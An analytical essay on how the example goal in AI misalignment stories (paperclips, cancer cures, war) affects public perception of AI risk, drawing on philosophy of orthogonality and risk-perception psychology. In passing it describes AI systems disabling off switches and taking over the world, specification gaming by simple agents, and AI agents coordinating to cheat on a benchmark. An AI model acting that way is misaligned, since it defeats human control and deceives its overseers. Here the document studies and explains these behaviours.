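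This makes the effect of a paperclip story hard to predict. The storyteller stipulates that the machine cares about nothing except paperclips, which rules out the good motives people would otherwise assume. Listeners who accept the stipulation should find the machine more frightening than OmegaAI. Listeners who can't accept it may decide that the scenario is silly and stop worrying. If both kinds of listener are common, the average answer to a question about danger could stay the same even if the story made many people more worried and many others less worried.

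### Whether it would reconsider

Some philosophers think the people in these studies are at least partly right. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but they don't think the two together make a valid argument.

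Müller and Cannon make the point with a chess computer like Omohundro's. An ordinary chess program has no information about anything outside the board. It can't be a threat to humanity until it realizes that electricity, computing power and its opponent's state of mind also affect its chances of winning. To realize this, it has to consider the wider situation beyond the game. Humans do this too, and it often leads them to set aside the goal of winning. An adult playing against a small child may see that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider enough of the wider situation to plot against its opponents could not also consider whether chess is worth playing.

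Müller and Cannon also imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual argument, this machine could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently couldn't work out that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on what the machine can think arbitrary. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand or making paperclips could think it over and change, so Müller and Cannon would expect a superintelligence to be able to as well.

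They do not conclude that AI is safe. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and they allow that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

Dung replies that Müller and Cannon have shown only that a superintelligence would be able to reconsider its goal, not that it would want to change it. The machine might write better ethics papers than any human and correctly conclude that it ought to stop making paperclips. But it would need a motive to act on that conclusion, and by assumption its only basic motive is to have more paperclips. So it has the same reason to keep its goal as Omohundro's chess machine. Dung compares this to someone who wants their football team to win. They have a reason not to let that goal change, since they might then join the other side and make their old team more likely to lose.

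Humans sometimes change even their deepest goals, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that a machine's final goal may be like the human drive for food or oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. He also points to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to get as high a score as possible under a rule its designers choose. The same method can make a system skilled at scoring under almost any rule. Some systems that play video games have competently pursued a pointless goal, collecting points by going round in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. But these systems could do very little else, and Dung admits that we don't know whether designers could produce broad, real-world competence with just any scoring rule.

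A more ambitious philosophical objection combines two views. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths. Moral internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. If both are right, and a superintelligence could discover the moral truths, it seems it would have to be motivated to follow them. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

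Dung argues that this misunderstands internalism, using the example of a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people can exist, only that they are making sincere moral judgements when they use words like "ought". Internalists could say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

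Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider other ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour. A machine might treat people well because doing so is useful, because it has a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it comes to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each to be insufficient, or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring it about. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* adds that a superintelligence might adopt several conflicting goals and be unable to act.

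Dung seems to have the stronger argument about what is possible, but his reply works best for a machine with only one final goal. Müller and Cannon's examples all involve people, who have many final goals. The adult lets the child win at chess because he also cares about the child's enjoyment. A machine with several goals could likewise have a reason to give one of them up. Philosophers like the paperclip maximizer because its single goal simplifies the reasoning, but that also makes it unlike any mind listeners have met. Their doubts may arise as much because it has only one goal as because that goal is pointless. A machine that cared only about curing cancer would be just as strange, but listeners may not notice because they can imagine a devoted doctor.

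Showing that a superintelligence could have a pointless goal also doesn't show that it is likely to have one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals but then rely on a much stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. A listener can accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible, just as a planet made of gold is possible, and still ask why anyone should expect one.

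### From green tea to catastrophe

Thorstad asks the same question about misalignment in general. In his example, a machine that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but would give people little to fear. An argument for catastrophe also has to establish what he calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", in which a machine pursues a goal to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In what he calls catastrophic underweighting, the machine cares far too little about whether people lose control of their future. In rapid swamping, it may care about this quite a lot, but another goal can outweigh it. For example, a machine might value human freedom at a million points and every paperclip at one point. It would then prefer to take over once doing so let it make more than a million extra paperclips. If each additional paperclip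 were instead worth less than the one before, so that no quantity could be worth more than a thousand points in total, the machine would still be wrong about the value of paperclips, but it would never trade human freedom for them.

The known cases of misaligned AI fall far short of either. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, which put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped down whole forests elsewhere. Both systems were very simple, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as developers train more capable systems in a wider range of situations.

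That may be too optimistic, since a more capable system can also do more damage with the same error. But he is right that somebody needs to explain how a small mistake would grow into an enormous one. The paperclip story doesn't, because the machine is extreme from the beginning. Overvaluing green tea, his own example, is about as trivial a goal as overvaluing paperclips, yet it frightens nobody. The paperclip machine is dangerous because nothing limits or competes with its goal, so writers who want to explain misalignment may be drawing attention to the wrong feature when they emphasize how silly the goal is.

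### Machines that know what people mean

Language models have given sceptics a further objection. In the factory version of the paperclip story, and in the version of the cancer story where a machine cures cancer by eliminating humans, the AI causes disaster by following an instruction too literally. Chatbots seldom do this. Thorstad argues that designers won't have to rely on a crude written goal, because language models already show a good understanding of morality and are much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. When he asked GPT-4o about copying the agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests, its answer was that this would be a poor strategy, because the game rewarded opened chests.

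The standard reply is that a superintelligence could know exactly what its makers meant and still not be motivated to do it, just as a con artist knows what his victim wants but has no interest in providing it. Dung's distinction between moral reasoning and motivation applies equally to instructions.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI is safe because it understands us. It is less good against a stronger version of the objection, based on the evidence that language models usually carry out requests as people intended across a huge range of ordinary tasks. Anyone who rejects this version has to argue that good behaviour now is a poor guide to how much more powerful systems will behave. Myers and Everett offer some support for that argument when they point out that training a system with human feedback makes it act in line with people's preferences, which is not the same as making it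 care about their welfare. The two may look identical from the outside until the system can gain by ignoring what people want.

On the other side, OpenAI agents coordinated their cheating on a security benchmark, even though their underlying models could very probably have explained why a tester would object. But those agents were working on impossible tasks, and one striking incident has to be weighed against the many times AI systems have helped people without misbehaving.

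The objection is strongest against stories in which a machine follows an order with foolish literalness, whether the order is for paperclips or a cancer cure, and has little force against stories in which training produces a goal that nobody chose. People who use chatbots every day are probably harder to persuade with the first kind of story than people were in 2003, though this is a guess based on how the technology has changed.

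### Big disasters and small causes

The paperclip example may also seem implausible because of what psychologists call proportionality bias, people's tendency to expect big events of any kind to have big causes. Making paperclips may seem too trivial a goal to lead to the end of the world.

Much of the research concerns assassinations. In 1979 the psychologists McCauley and Jacques found that people were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy when an attempt to kill a president succeeded than when it failed. In *A major event has a major cause* (2007), Leman and Cinnirella gave 64 people one of four versions of a report about a shooting. Again, participants were more likely to endorse a conspiracy if the president died than if he survived.

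That could be sensible reasoning, because a group of conspirators may be more likely to succeed than one man with a gun. LeBoeuf and Norton (2010), in *Consequence-Cause Matching*, designed their experiments to rule this out. They made the size of the consequences depend on a later event unrelated to the original cause. In one story, a student's computer crashes and he loses an important paper. His professor either gives him more time, and all is well, or refuses, and he fails the class and loses a job offer. The professor's decision is not evidence of what caused the crash. Yet 73% of those who read the unhappy version blamed a worldwide computer virus rather than a faulty fan, compared with 56% of those who read the happy one.

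In their assassination story, the president always dies, and a British prime minister's later response leads either to world war or to peace. In the war version, 76% of participants attributed the assassination to a conspiracy, compared with 54% in the peace version. The researchers even found the effect with physical size. In that story, all the animals in a zoo catch a disease, and participants decide whether a new bear or a new rabbit brought it in. The bear was chosen by 36% of participants when most of the animals died, compared with 20% when most survived.

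These differences are sizeable, but the evidence for them is not strong. The participants were students, the groups were small, and most of the results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. In a doctoral thesis, Brotherton (2013) tried to extend the work with a story about a bomb under an office building, which killed nobody, six people or 600 people depending on the version. The 102 students were no more likely to suspect a conspiracy when more people died. Brotherton suggests that the bombing may be dramatic enough to raise suspicion even when it kills nobody. His questions about the cause also gave inconsistent results, so the experiment may have been a poor test. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a higher death toll automatically makes people look for a grander cause.

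Applying this research to paperclips is an inference, because the participants knew what had happened and had to work out why, whereas someone who hears a story about misaligned AI is told the cause and has to judge whether the disaster would follow. Brotherton describes a more general rule of thumb, that "like goes with like", which affects predictions as well as explanations, so the bias might work in this direction too. Its effect would also depend on what the listener regards as the cause. Paperclips seem absurdly small as the cause of a disaster, but a machine far more intelligent than any human is about as big as the effect. A writer might be able to encourage the second reading by describing the machine's power before mentioning its goal.

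LeBoeuf and Norton found that people also match good causes with good outcomes. In one of their stories, a man argues with his wife, stops to buy her flowers, and gets to work 25 minutes late. 75% of participants chose the argument as the main reason he was late when he was then fired, but only 40% did when he ended up with the promise of a promotion. If people judge AI stories in the same way, curing cancer should seem large enough to explain a catastrophe but too good, while making paperclips should seem too small. Winning a war would match a catastrophe in both size and badness, so it should sound like the most natural of the three goals for a machine that destroys the world.

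## Dread, familiarity and benefit in risk perception

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some hazards seem riskier than others. In their main method, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same scales, such as how much dread each one arouses and how new it is, and researchers look for patterns behind the ratings. These patterns predict well which hazards people will call risky. It is less clear that they apply to stories about misaligned AI, because the main hazard in every such story is the AI, whatever its goal. A story about war may therefore not make AI sound more dangerous than one about paperclips, even though war is more frightening.

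### How the ratings work

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics (listed in a review by Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*). People rated whether the risk is taken voluntarily, how soon it causes harm, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far people can control it and how new it is. They also rated whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how severe its consequences are.

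These scales overlap. For example, hazards that seem uncontrollable also tend to seem catastrophic. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that groups scales whose ratings rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor. Clahsen and colleagues report that three factors have appeared repeatedly in this research: dread risk, unknown risk and the number of people exposed. Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1978 study, made the first two famous in a 1987 article that used them as the axes of a scatterplot of hazards. *Mapping acceptance* describes this plot as a "cognitive map".

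A hazard has a high dread score if it seems severe, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. It has a high unknown score if it seems new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* (Meier and Song, 2025) reports that dread has had more influence than the unknown factor on how risky people think a hazard is overall and on whether they want it regulated.

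A misaligned superintelligence ought to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, because it would be catastrophic and uncontrollable, and nobody has ever seen one. According to a recent review, *High impact low probability events*, people find rare disasters of this kind highly threatening because of their possible consequences, while the low probability makes the risk hard to assess accurately.

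The nine scales measure how bad and how frightening a hazard seems, not how likely people think the harm is, so they are closer to measures of perceived severity than of perceived plausibility.

Newer questionnaires do include questions about likelihood. Meier and Song describe one with four parts: how the hazard makes people feel, how severe it would be, how likely it is to occur, and how likely it is to harm them if it does. In earlier tests, answers about feelings and severity consistently predicted how risky people said a hazard was, while answers about likelihood were weaker and less consistent predictors. Answers to a general question about how risky AI is may therefore reflect how bad people think the outcome would be more than how likely they think it is. If changing the example goal mainly affects plausibility, a survey with only that question could miss most of the effect.

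### A thousand hazards

Thirty hazards is a small sample for drawing conclusions about risk in general. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence, which they call the Basel Risk Norms. One group of 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the hazards were, on a scale from -100 to 100. A second group of 2,360 people each rated 20 hazards on nine scales very similar to those from 1978. Because the groups were separate, nobody's answer about dread could influence their own answer about riskiness.

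The researchers then tested whether the nine scales could predict riskiness. They fitted a formula to most of the hazards, used it to predict the riskiness of the rest, and repeated this with different divisions of the list. The scales explained 81.8% of the variation in average riskiness. This is impressive, although some of the questions, such as "How fatal are the consequences?", are close to asking "How risky is it?" and would be expected to help predict the answer.

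The two classic factors only partly reappeared. Two components explained almost 80% of the variation in the nine scales, but the first explained most of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. As expected, the first component included dread and fatality. But newness and being unknown to the people exposed, which the classic account would place in the second component, were at least as closely related to the first. Hussain and colleagues conclude that two dimensions may be too simple for such a wide range of hazards.

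They also tried to predict riskiness from free associations, which are the words that come to mind when people see a given word. A model trained on these associations explained 74.9% of the variation in riskiness without using any of the nine scales. The scales alone explained 81.8%, and the two together explained 91.0%, so the associations contain information about perceived riskiness that the scales don't capture. Much of this information concerned a word's emotional associations and how common or familiar the word is.

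This is some evidence that an example goal could affect people through its associations, since "war" and "paperclips" bring very different things to mind. But the model predicts how risky people think war is, not how risky they think a machine is when its description mentions war. The researchers warn that ratings of single words and two-word phrases are poorly suited to capturing context.

### AI beside cancer and war

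Hussain and colleagues report patterns across the whole list and do not compare the scores for AI, cancer and war. *Using data visualization to understand risk perception*, an account of a workshop on the same data by the Center for Cognitive and Decision Sciences in Basel, says that many of the riskiest words concern crime, war or violence, and that people also consider some health-related items and technologies quite risky.

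An American survey from the late 2010s allows a direct comparison. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman had 3,000 people compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. The results are in his *Priorities for Preventive Action* and its supplement. In the table, 1 is the highest rank and 100 the lowest.

| Risk | Worry | Disaster potential | Harm | Government's responsibility to protect people | Priority for public spending |
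|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 7 | 5 | 96 | 1 | 21 |
| Warfare | 21 | 29 | 68 | 7 | 24 |
| Artificial intelligence | 90 | 97 | 95 | 69 | 88 |

AI ranked below asteroid collisions and volcanic eruptions for disaster potential, and above only nanotechnology, hernias and extraterrestrials. These answers predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to what people think now. But they show that the term "artificial intelligence" alone did little to suggest disaster, even though Yudkowsky and others had by then been telling the paperclip story for well over a decade. Most respondents had probably never heard it.

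The nuclear war row is more useful for thinking about misalignment. Respondents put nuclear war near the bottom for harm, presumably because it was not killing anyone, but near the top for worry. People can fear a risk that has no record of past deaths. Misaligned superintelligence has no such record either, but most people have seen pictures of a mushroom cloud, and there is no equivalent picture of an AI takeover.

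Friedman's main finding was that people's spending priorities depend more on their values than on how much harm they think a risk does. His respondents knew roughly which risks kill the most people, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. They ranked terrorism only 51st for deaths but third for priority, because they considered it exceptionally unfair to its victims and thought the government had a special duty to prevent it. They also ranked both kinds of war far above cancer for government responsibility. A story about a military AI might therefore increase support for government action without making anyone think that misalignment is more likely or would be worse.

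Cancer is the danger in Friedman's survey, but in a story about misaligned AI it is what the machine is supposed to eliminate, so people's dread of the disease could make the project more attractive. War is different because it remains part of the story when the machine's goal is to win it.

A more recent survey, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), measured dread and unfamiliarity directly. Its participants were 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, surveyed in April 2025. They rated the overall riskiness of seven digital hazards and answered nine further questions about each, five about dread and four about the unknown.

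Generative AI was the only one of the seven digital hazards that was high in both dread and the unknown. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their attitudes to digital threats, and AI was the least familiar hazard in every group. Yet AI and ordinary internet browsing ranked as the least risky overall, while credential theft, identity theft and malware ranked as the riskiest.

AI scored high on both factors but still seemed less risky than malware. One reason is that the researchers defined generative AI as technology that produces text, images and videos, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Participants were therefore comparing a useful product with crimes, and the researchers had not asked them about a machine that escapes human control. Another reason is that participants who gave a hazard a higher dread score also tended to call it riskier, but unknown scores were generally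 only weakly linked to riskiness in this survey.

If people who hear "AI risk" think of a chatbot, a story about misalignment has to replace that picture before the machine's goal can make any difference. Whether people read such a story at all may well affect their perception of the risk more than whether the AI in it is trying to make paperclips or cure cancer, though none of these surveys compared the two effects.

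### When useful things seem safer

The riskier people think a technology is, the smaller they tend to think its benefits are, even though something can be both risky and beneficial, as a strong painkiller can. Alhakami and Slovic described this inverse relation in 1994. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found a similar opposition between AI's perceived value to society and its perceived social risk.

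The usual explanation for the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is the affect heuristic, which means judging both by how good or bad something feels. On this account, someone who feels good about vaccines will rate them as both useful and safe without considering the two questions separately. The inverse relation doesn't prove that feelings are responsible, because a person may have good evidence that a product is both useless and dangerous. But if the explanation is right, changing how people feel about a technology should change their judgement of its risk, even if they learn nothing new about its safety.

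Under the affect heuristic, a machine built to cure cancer should seem less dangerous than an equally powerful machine built to win a war. It is less clear how dangerous the paperclip machine will seem. The old LessWrong entry recommended it because its goal arouses little feeling, so people's reactions might depend mostly on the machine itself. But if people usually think that technologies with few benefits are riskier, the paperclip machine could seem more dangerous than the cancer machine simply because nobody needs what it makes, and paperclips would be a less neutral example than their defenders suppose.

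In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured how much perceived risk and benefit each contribute to the public's opinion of AI. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany, using 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from creating jobs to perceiving humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 statements on six-point scales for how likely they were to come true, how risky they were to that person personally, how useful they were, and how positive or negative the person felt about them overall.

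Perceived benefit predicted how positively people viewed the 71 statements more strongly than perceived risk did. Among statements with the same average risk rating, one rated a standard deviation higher on benefit tended to be viewed 0.71 standard deviations more positively. An equally large difference in risk, with benefit held equal, went with a view 0.50 standard deviations less positive. Together, risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively the statements were viewed.

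That figure needs some caution. It describes averages, each based on about 230 people, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone could predict a particular person's opinion nearly that accurately. Two of the questions were also very similar, since it is hard to call something useful without also being positive about it.

The result about likelihood bears more directly on example goals. Brauner and colleagues found no significant relation between how positively people viewed a statement and how likely they thought it was to come true. Participants rated many of the scenarios as likely, high in risk and low in benefit. Their estimates of likelihood therefore don't seem to reflect wishful thinking or pessimism. If the same is true of stories about misaligned AI, giving the AI a more attractive goal could improve people's opinion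 of the project without changing their estimate of the chance of disaster. This is only suggestive, because the statements described AI's abilities and effects briefly and did not explain how a well-meant goal could end in catastrophe.

Studies of medical and military AI provide more specific evidence on how people weigh benefits against risks in those two fields.

### Three stories with the same ending

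An invented example makes it easier to see which ratings a new goal could change. In this one, a research institute builds a superintelligent AI and gives it a single goal, which is making paperclips in the first version, curing cancer in the second and winning a war in the third. The rest of the story is the same in all three. The AI works out that it needs more computing power and that people might switch it off, so it disables the off switch and takes over the world's factories and power stations, and everyone dies.

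The table gives guesses at how an average reader would rate the three stories from 1 to 7. Nobody has collected these ratings. The first nine questions are adapted from the Basel Risk Norms, and the last is about benefit.

| Question (a higher number means more so) | Paperclips | Cancer | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it fatal? | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Does it kill large numbers of people at once? | 7 | 7 | 7 |
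| Is it beyond the control of those exposed? | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Does death come after a delay? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is it unknown to science? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Is it unknown to those exposed? | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Is it new? | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Are people exposed to it involuntarily? | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Do people dread it? | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Is the goal useful? | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The first four ratings depend on the outcome, which is the same in every version, so they shouldn't differ. The next few might differ slightly. War is old and familiar, which could make the third machine seem slightly less new. Some readers might feel that society willingly accepts certain dangers in medical research, and so rate the cancer machine as slightly less involuntary.

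The dread ratings are debatable because readers may respond to a story's wording as well as its ending. The ratings in the table are based on the assumption that they do. The paperclip story gets a 5 because some people will find it funny, and the war story gets a 7 because people are already afraid of war. But dread ought to depend on the ending, and extinction is equally dreadful whatever caused it, so a reader who takes all three endings seriously would give each of them a 7.

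The examples differ most in usefulness, with a five-point gap between paperclips and cancer. Opinions about the war machine would also vary widely among readers, depending on who is fighting and why, so an average of 3 could come from many 1s and many 6s.

These ratings suggest that people would consider the three machines about equally risky, perhaps the war machine slightly more so, since severity and dread best predict perceived risk. The affect heuristic suggests a larger gap, because people like the cancer machine's purpose and would therefore see it as safer. Readers may not like that purpose very much after learning that the machine kills everyone, and which prediction is right probably depends on how much their liking fades.

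The goal could affect readers' judgments more if the story's ending were less extreme than extinction. If the machine killed a few hundred people, some readers might accept the deaths in exchange for a cancer cure, but almost none would accept them for paperclips. An experiment that used only extinction stories could find no difference in severity simply because readers gave every version the top rating.

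None of the ten questions is about plausibility, so readers who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether any institute would build such a machine.

### From hazards to stories

All the survey results above compare different hazards or different people. Even large surveys of this kind can't show a writer choosing an example goal how the same people would respond to the same hazard with one detail changed.

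This is partly because hazards differ in many ways at once. Cancer kills millions of people a year, most families have some experience of it, and doctors can explain how it works. Any of these facts might explain why it worries people more than AI does, but none becomes true of an AI that is told to look for a cure. A pattern across hazards therefore doesn't show that changing an AI's example goal would change how risky people think it is.

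Dread and perceived risk can also be related differently across people than across hazards. In the survey by Carbone and colleagues, participants who dreaded generative AI more also considered it riskier. But generative AI was rated one of the two least risky hazards despite its high dread score. Neither pattern shows how a new description that made AI sound more dreadful would affect a particular person's judgement of it.

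The surveys also report averages. A cancer story might reassure readers who trust medical researchers and alarm those who have had a bad experience in a hospital, leaving the average unchanged.

Randomly assigning readers to the three versions would avoid most of these problems, but the order of the questions could still affect the results. Meier and Song randomly varied the order of risk questions for 1,352 people. When people rated likelihood first, their ratings of severity and feelings moved towards their likelihood ratings. Severity ratings also moved towards ratings of feelings when the questions about feelings came first. Likelihood ratings didn't change with question order.

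In an experiment on example goals, a question about feelings would probably get very different answers for goals involving cancer and goals involving war. Asking it before the severity question could create a difference in severity ratings between stories that both end in extinction. The safest order would be to ask how bad the outcome is, then how the story makes people feel, and then how likely the outcome is.

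## Curing cancer and winning wars as example goals

Curing cancer and winning a war both stir strong emotions, but nearly everyone hopes for the first, while many people dread the second. The affect heuristic therefore predicts that a machine built to cure cancer will seem safer than one built to win a war, but either example could also have the opposite effect. People may be angrier when a machine they trusted to heal them kills people than when a factory machine does, and those who fear an enemy may welcome a dangerous weapon if their own side owns it.

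Researchers have studied reactions to medical AI and to autonomous weapons separately, and mostly with systems far weaker than those in the stories.

### How a cancer machine kills

The best-known cancer story comes from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where it illustrates what he calls the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. Russell gives two modern versions. In one, a machine asked to cure cancer gives everybody tumours to speed up its research. In the other, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. Both requests are for something good but leave out a condition so obvious that nobody thought to mention it.

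An AI told to cure cancer could take over the world to get more computing power for its research, and people would die as a side effect, as they do in the paperclip story. In Russell's story, the AI attacks its patients instead. A researcher who gave one group the paperclip story and another group Russell's would therefore be changing both the goal and whether people are harmed by a side effect or an attack.

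The cancer story starts with something AI companies promise. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power AI might figure out how to cure cancer, and he used this to argue for building more data centres. Readers can easily see who would want such a machine. Altman's reasoning also resembles the step in the misalignment argument where a machine seeks more computing power to achieve its goal, except that here people are seeking it, and they also care about other things. These real-world parallels probably make the beginning of a cancer story more believable than the beginning of a paperclip story. The ending still requires a machine that pursues nothing but a cure, and a reader who has been picturing an ordinary research company may find that harder to accept.

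### When a protector does the harm

Research on betrayal suggests that people may react more strongly to harm from a machine that they trusted to protect them.

Jonathan Koehler, a law professor, and Andrew Gershoff, a marketing professor, call this reaction betrayal aversion. In experiments they published in 2003, people responded more negatively to a burglary by a security guard than to a burglary by an ordinary thief. The effect extended to objects. Students awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator did.

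*The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes an experiment in which Koehler and Gershoff had people choose between identical cars with different air bags. With the first air bag, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2%. With the second, it was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the force of the air bag would kill someone who would otherwise have survived. The second car is almost twice as safe, but a column in Newsday reports that most people said they would pick the first. When the researchers attributed the extra 0.01% to other factors that might make the air bag come out harder, most people picked the second car. So most participants could see which car was safer, but they were put off when the air bag would be to blame for a death.

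In a later experiment, most participants preferred a smoke alarm with a 2% risk of death to one with a 1% risk plus a 0.01% risk from fires started by its own wiring, according to The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), a blog post that quotes the study at length. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a preregistered experiment by other researchers, presented hypothetical scenarios to 888 Americans in March 2021. More than a third were betrayal averse, and this lowered acceptance of a vaccine by 8% to 26%.

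Suppose a medical AI would cut a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 10%, but would add a 0.1% risk that it turns on them and kills them. (These numbers are invented.) The total risk would fall to 10.1%, yet the air-bag results suggest that many people would refuse. If the 0.1% were a risk of human extinction, refusing would be much easier to defend, because everyone else would bear that risk too.

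Even with air bags, people may have good reasons to refuse. Koehler and Gershoff defended the aversion in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005). In a later paper on smoke alarms, they argued that betrayals do damage beyond the immediate deaths by weakening the trust people need to place in safety equipment. On that view, someone could rationally accept a slightly higher risk of death to avoid a betrayal.

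Some details of a story should weaken the reaction to betrayal. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that more people chose the safer product when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action, or when the researchers added positive imagery. Russell's machine acts against its patients, so it should provoke a stronger reaction than a machine that found a cure and failed to release it, even if the same number of people died in both cases. The imagery result makes the effect of a cancer story harder to predict, because a hopeful opening about patients going home from hospital might soften readers' response to the betrayal that follows.

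In the air-bag and smoke-alarm experiments, the researchers told participants exactly how likely each kind of death was, so the results show that people give extra weight to harm from a protector, but not that they think such harm is more likely. Betrayal could make the outcome of a cancer story seem worse without making it more plausible. The affect heuristic concerns overall riskiness, which combines how likely a harm seems with how bad it seems. A reader could think that a cancer machine will probably turn out well and also that its turning on patients would be the worst betrayal imaginable. The two predictions therefore conflict only if a survey asks a single question about how risky the machine is.

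### Betrayal by a machine

People do talk about machines this way. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed into the Java Sea in 2018, killing all 189 people on board, the columnist Timothy Egan wrote in *The New York Times* of the automatic system that had worked against the pilots, "The killer was supposed to save lives." But in experiments with money, people often seem to mind betrayal less when a machine is responsible.

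Economists study betrayal with trust games. In the version that Aimone and colleagues used, an investor can either end the game at once, which gives both players $10, or trust the other player, who then shares a larger sum fairly or keeps most of it. In a comparison game, chance determines how the money is divided. Someone is betrayal averse if they demand better odds of a fair split from a person than from chance.

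In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally demanded better odds from a person. But among the 56 students tested by Aimone and colleagues, 45% were betrayal averse, while 32% preferred to take their chances with a person, and the average difference in the odds they demanded was only about four percentage points. The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment in which people took the risk 63% of the time when a computer chose at random and 49% when a human had chosen. It also reports evidence against betrayal aversion from other researchers.

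Kormylo's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill*, tested something closer to an AI with a goal than a random number generator is. Its 275 participants invested money in a simulated market and could hand each decision to an adviser. Some had a business student called Brandon, whom they met over Zoom, and others had an algorithm. Both advisers used the same formula, and participants knew that people who took the advice earned more on average.

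After ten rounds, Kormylo warned some participants that the adviser would occasionally invest too much on purpose, even when the market was not clearly good, and warned others that it would occasionally err by accident. The table gives the share of the remaining 30 decisions that participants handed over.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Occasional accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
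| Occasional deliberate over-investment | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about deliberate over-investment reduced people's use of Brandon, the human adviser, but not their use of the algorithm. The groups had only 42 to 51 people each, and the main results were statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.023 for the fall in Brandon's use and p = 0.031 for the contrast with the algorithm). Kormylo also saw signs of some aversion to the algorithm in the first few rounds after the warning, but it faded. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that avoiding the human adviser cost participants 20% of their earnings, while people with the algorithm lost nothing.

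If people can't feel betrayed by an algorithm, the cancer story loses much of its supposed extra emotional impact. But people did react to air bags and fire alarms as traitors, and those are simpler than any algorithm. People may have reacted differently to the trading program because it offered only profit, whereas they buy an air bag for protection, or because the trading game had much lower stakes. A machine that cures cancer is meant to protect people, like an air bag, and the stakes are life and death.

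Readers may also expect more of a superintelligence than of a trading program. Myers and Everett's participants thought an AI would care more about morality as it became smarter, and people who expect a machine to care about them have more reason to feel betrayed when it doesn't. On balance, the cancer machine looks more like the air bag, so some betrayal effect seems likely, though its size is unknown.

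### Is medical AI frightening?

People's existing views of AI in medicine can also help predict their reaction, and one study appears to show that they consider it unusually risky. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) asked 399 people in Britain and the United States about 25 uses of AI. Each person rated about half of them on three questions about risk to society and three about value to society. The researchers were surprised to find that assisted surgery, medical diagnosis and drug combination formed the group rated riskiest.

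The paper seems to have swapped the labels "risk" and "value" at some point, which is a serious problem for this result. In the table of participants' overall averages, risk is 2.99 and value is 2.78. Averaging the published scores for the 25 applications should give roughly the same numbers, but it gives 2.79 for risk and 3.00 for value. The individual results also make much more sense with the labels reversed.

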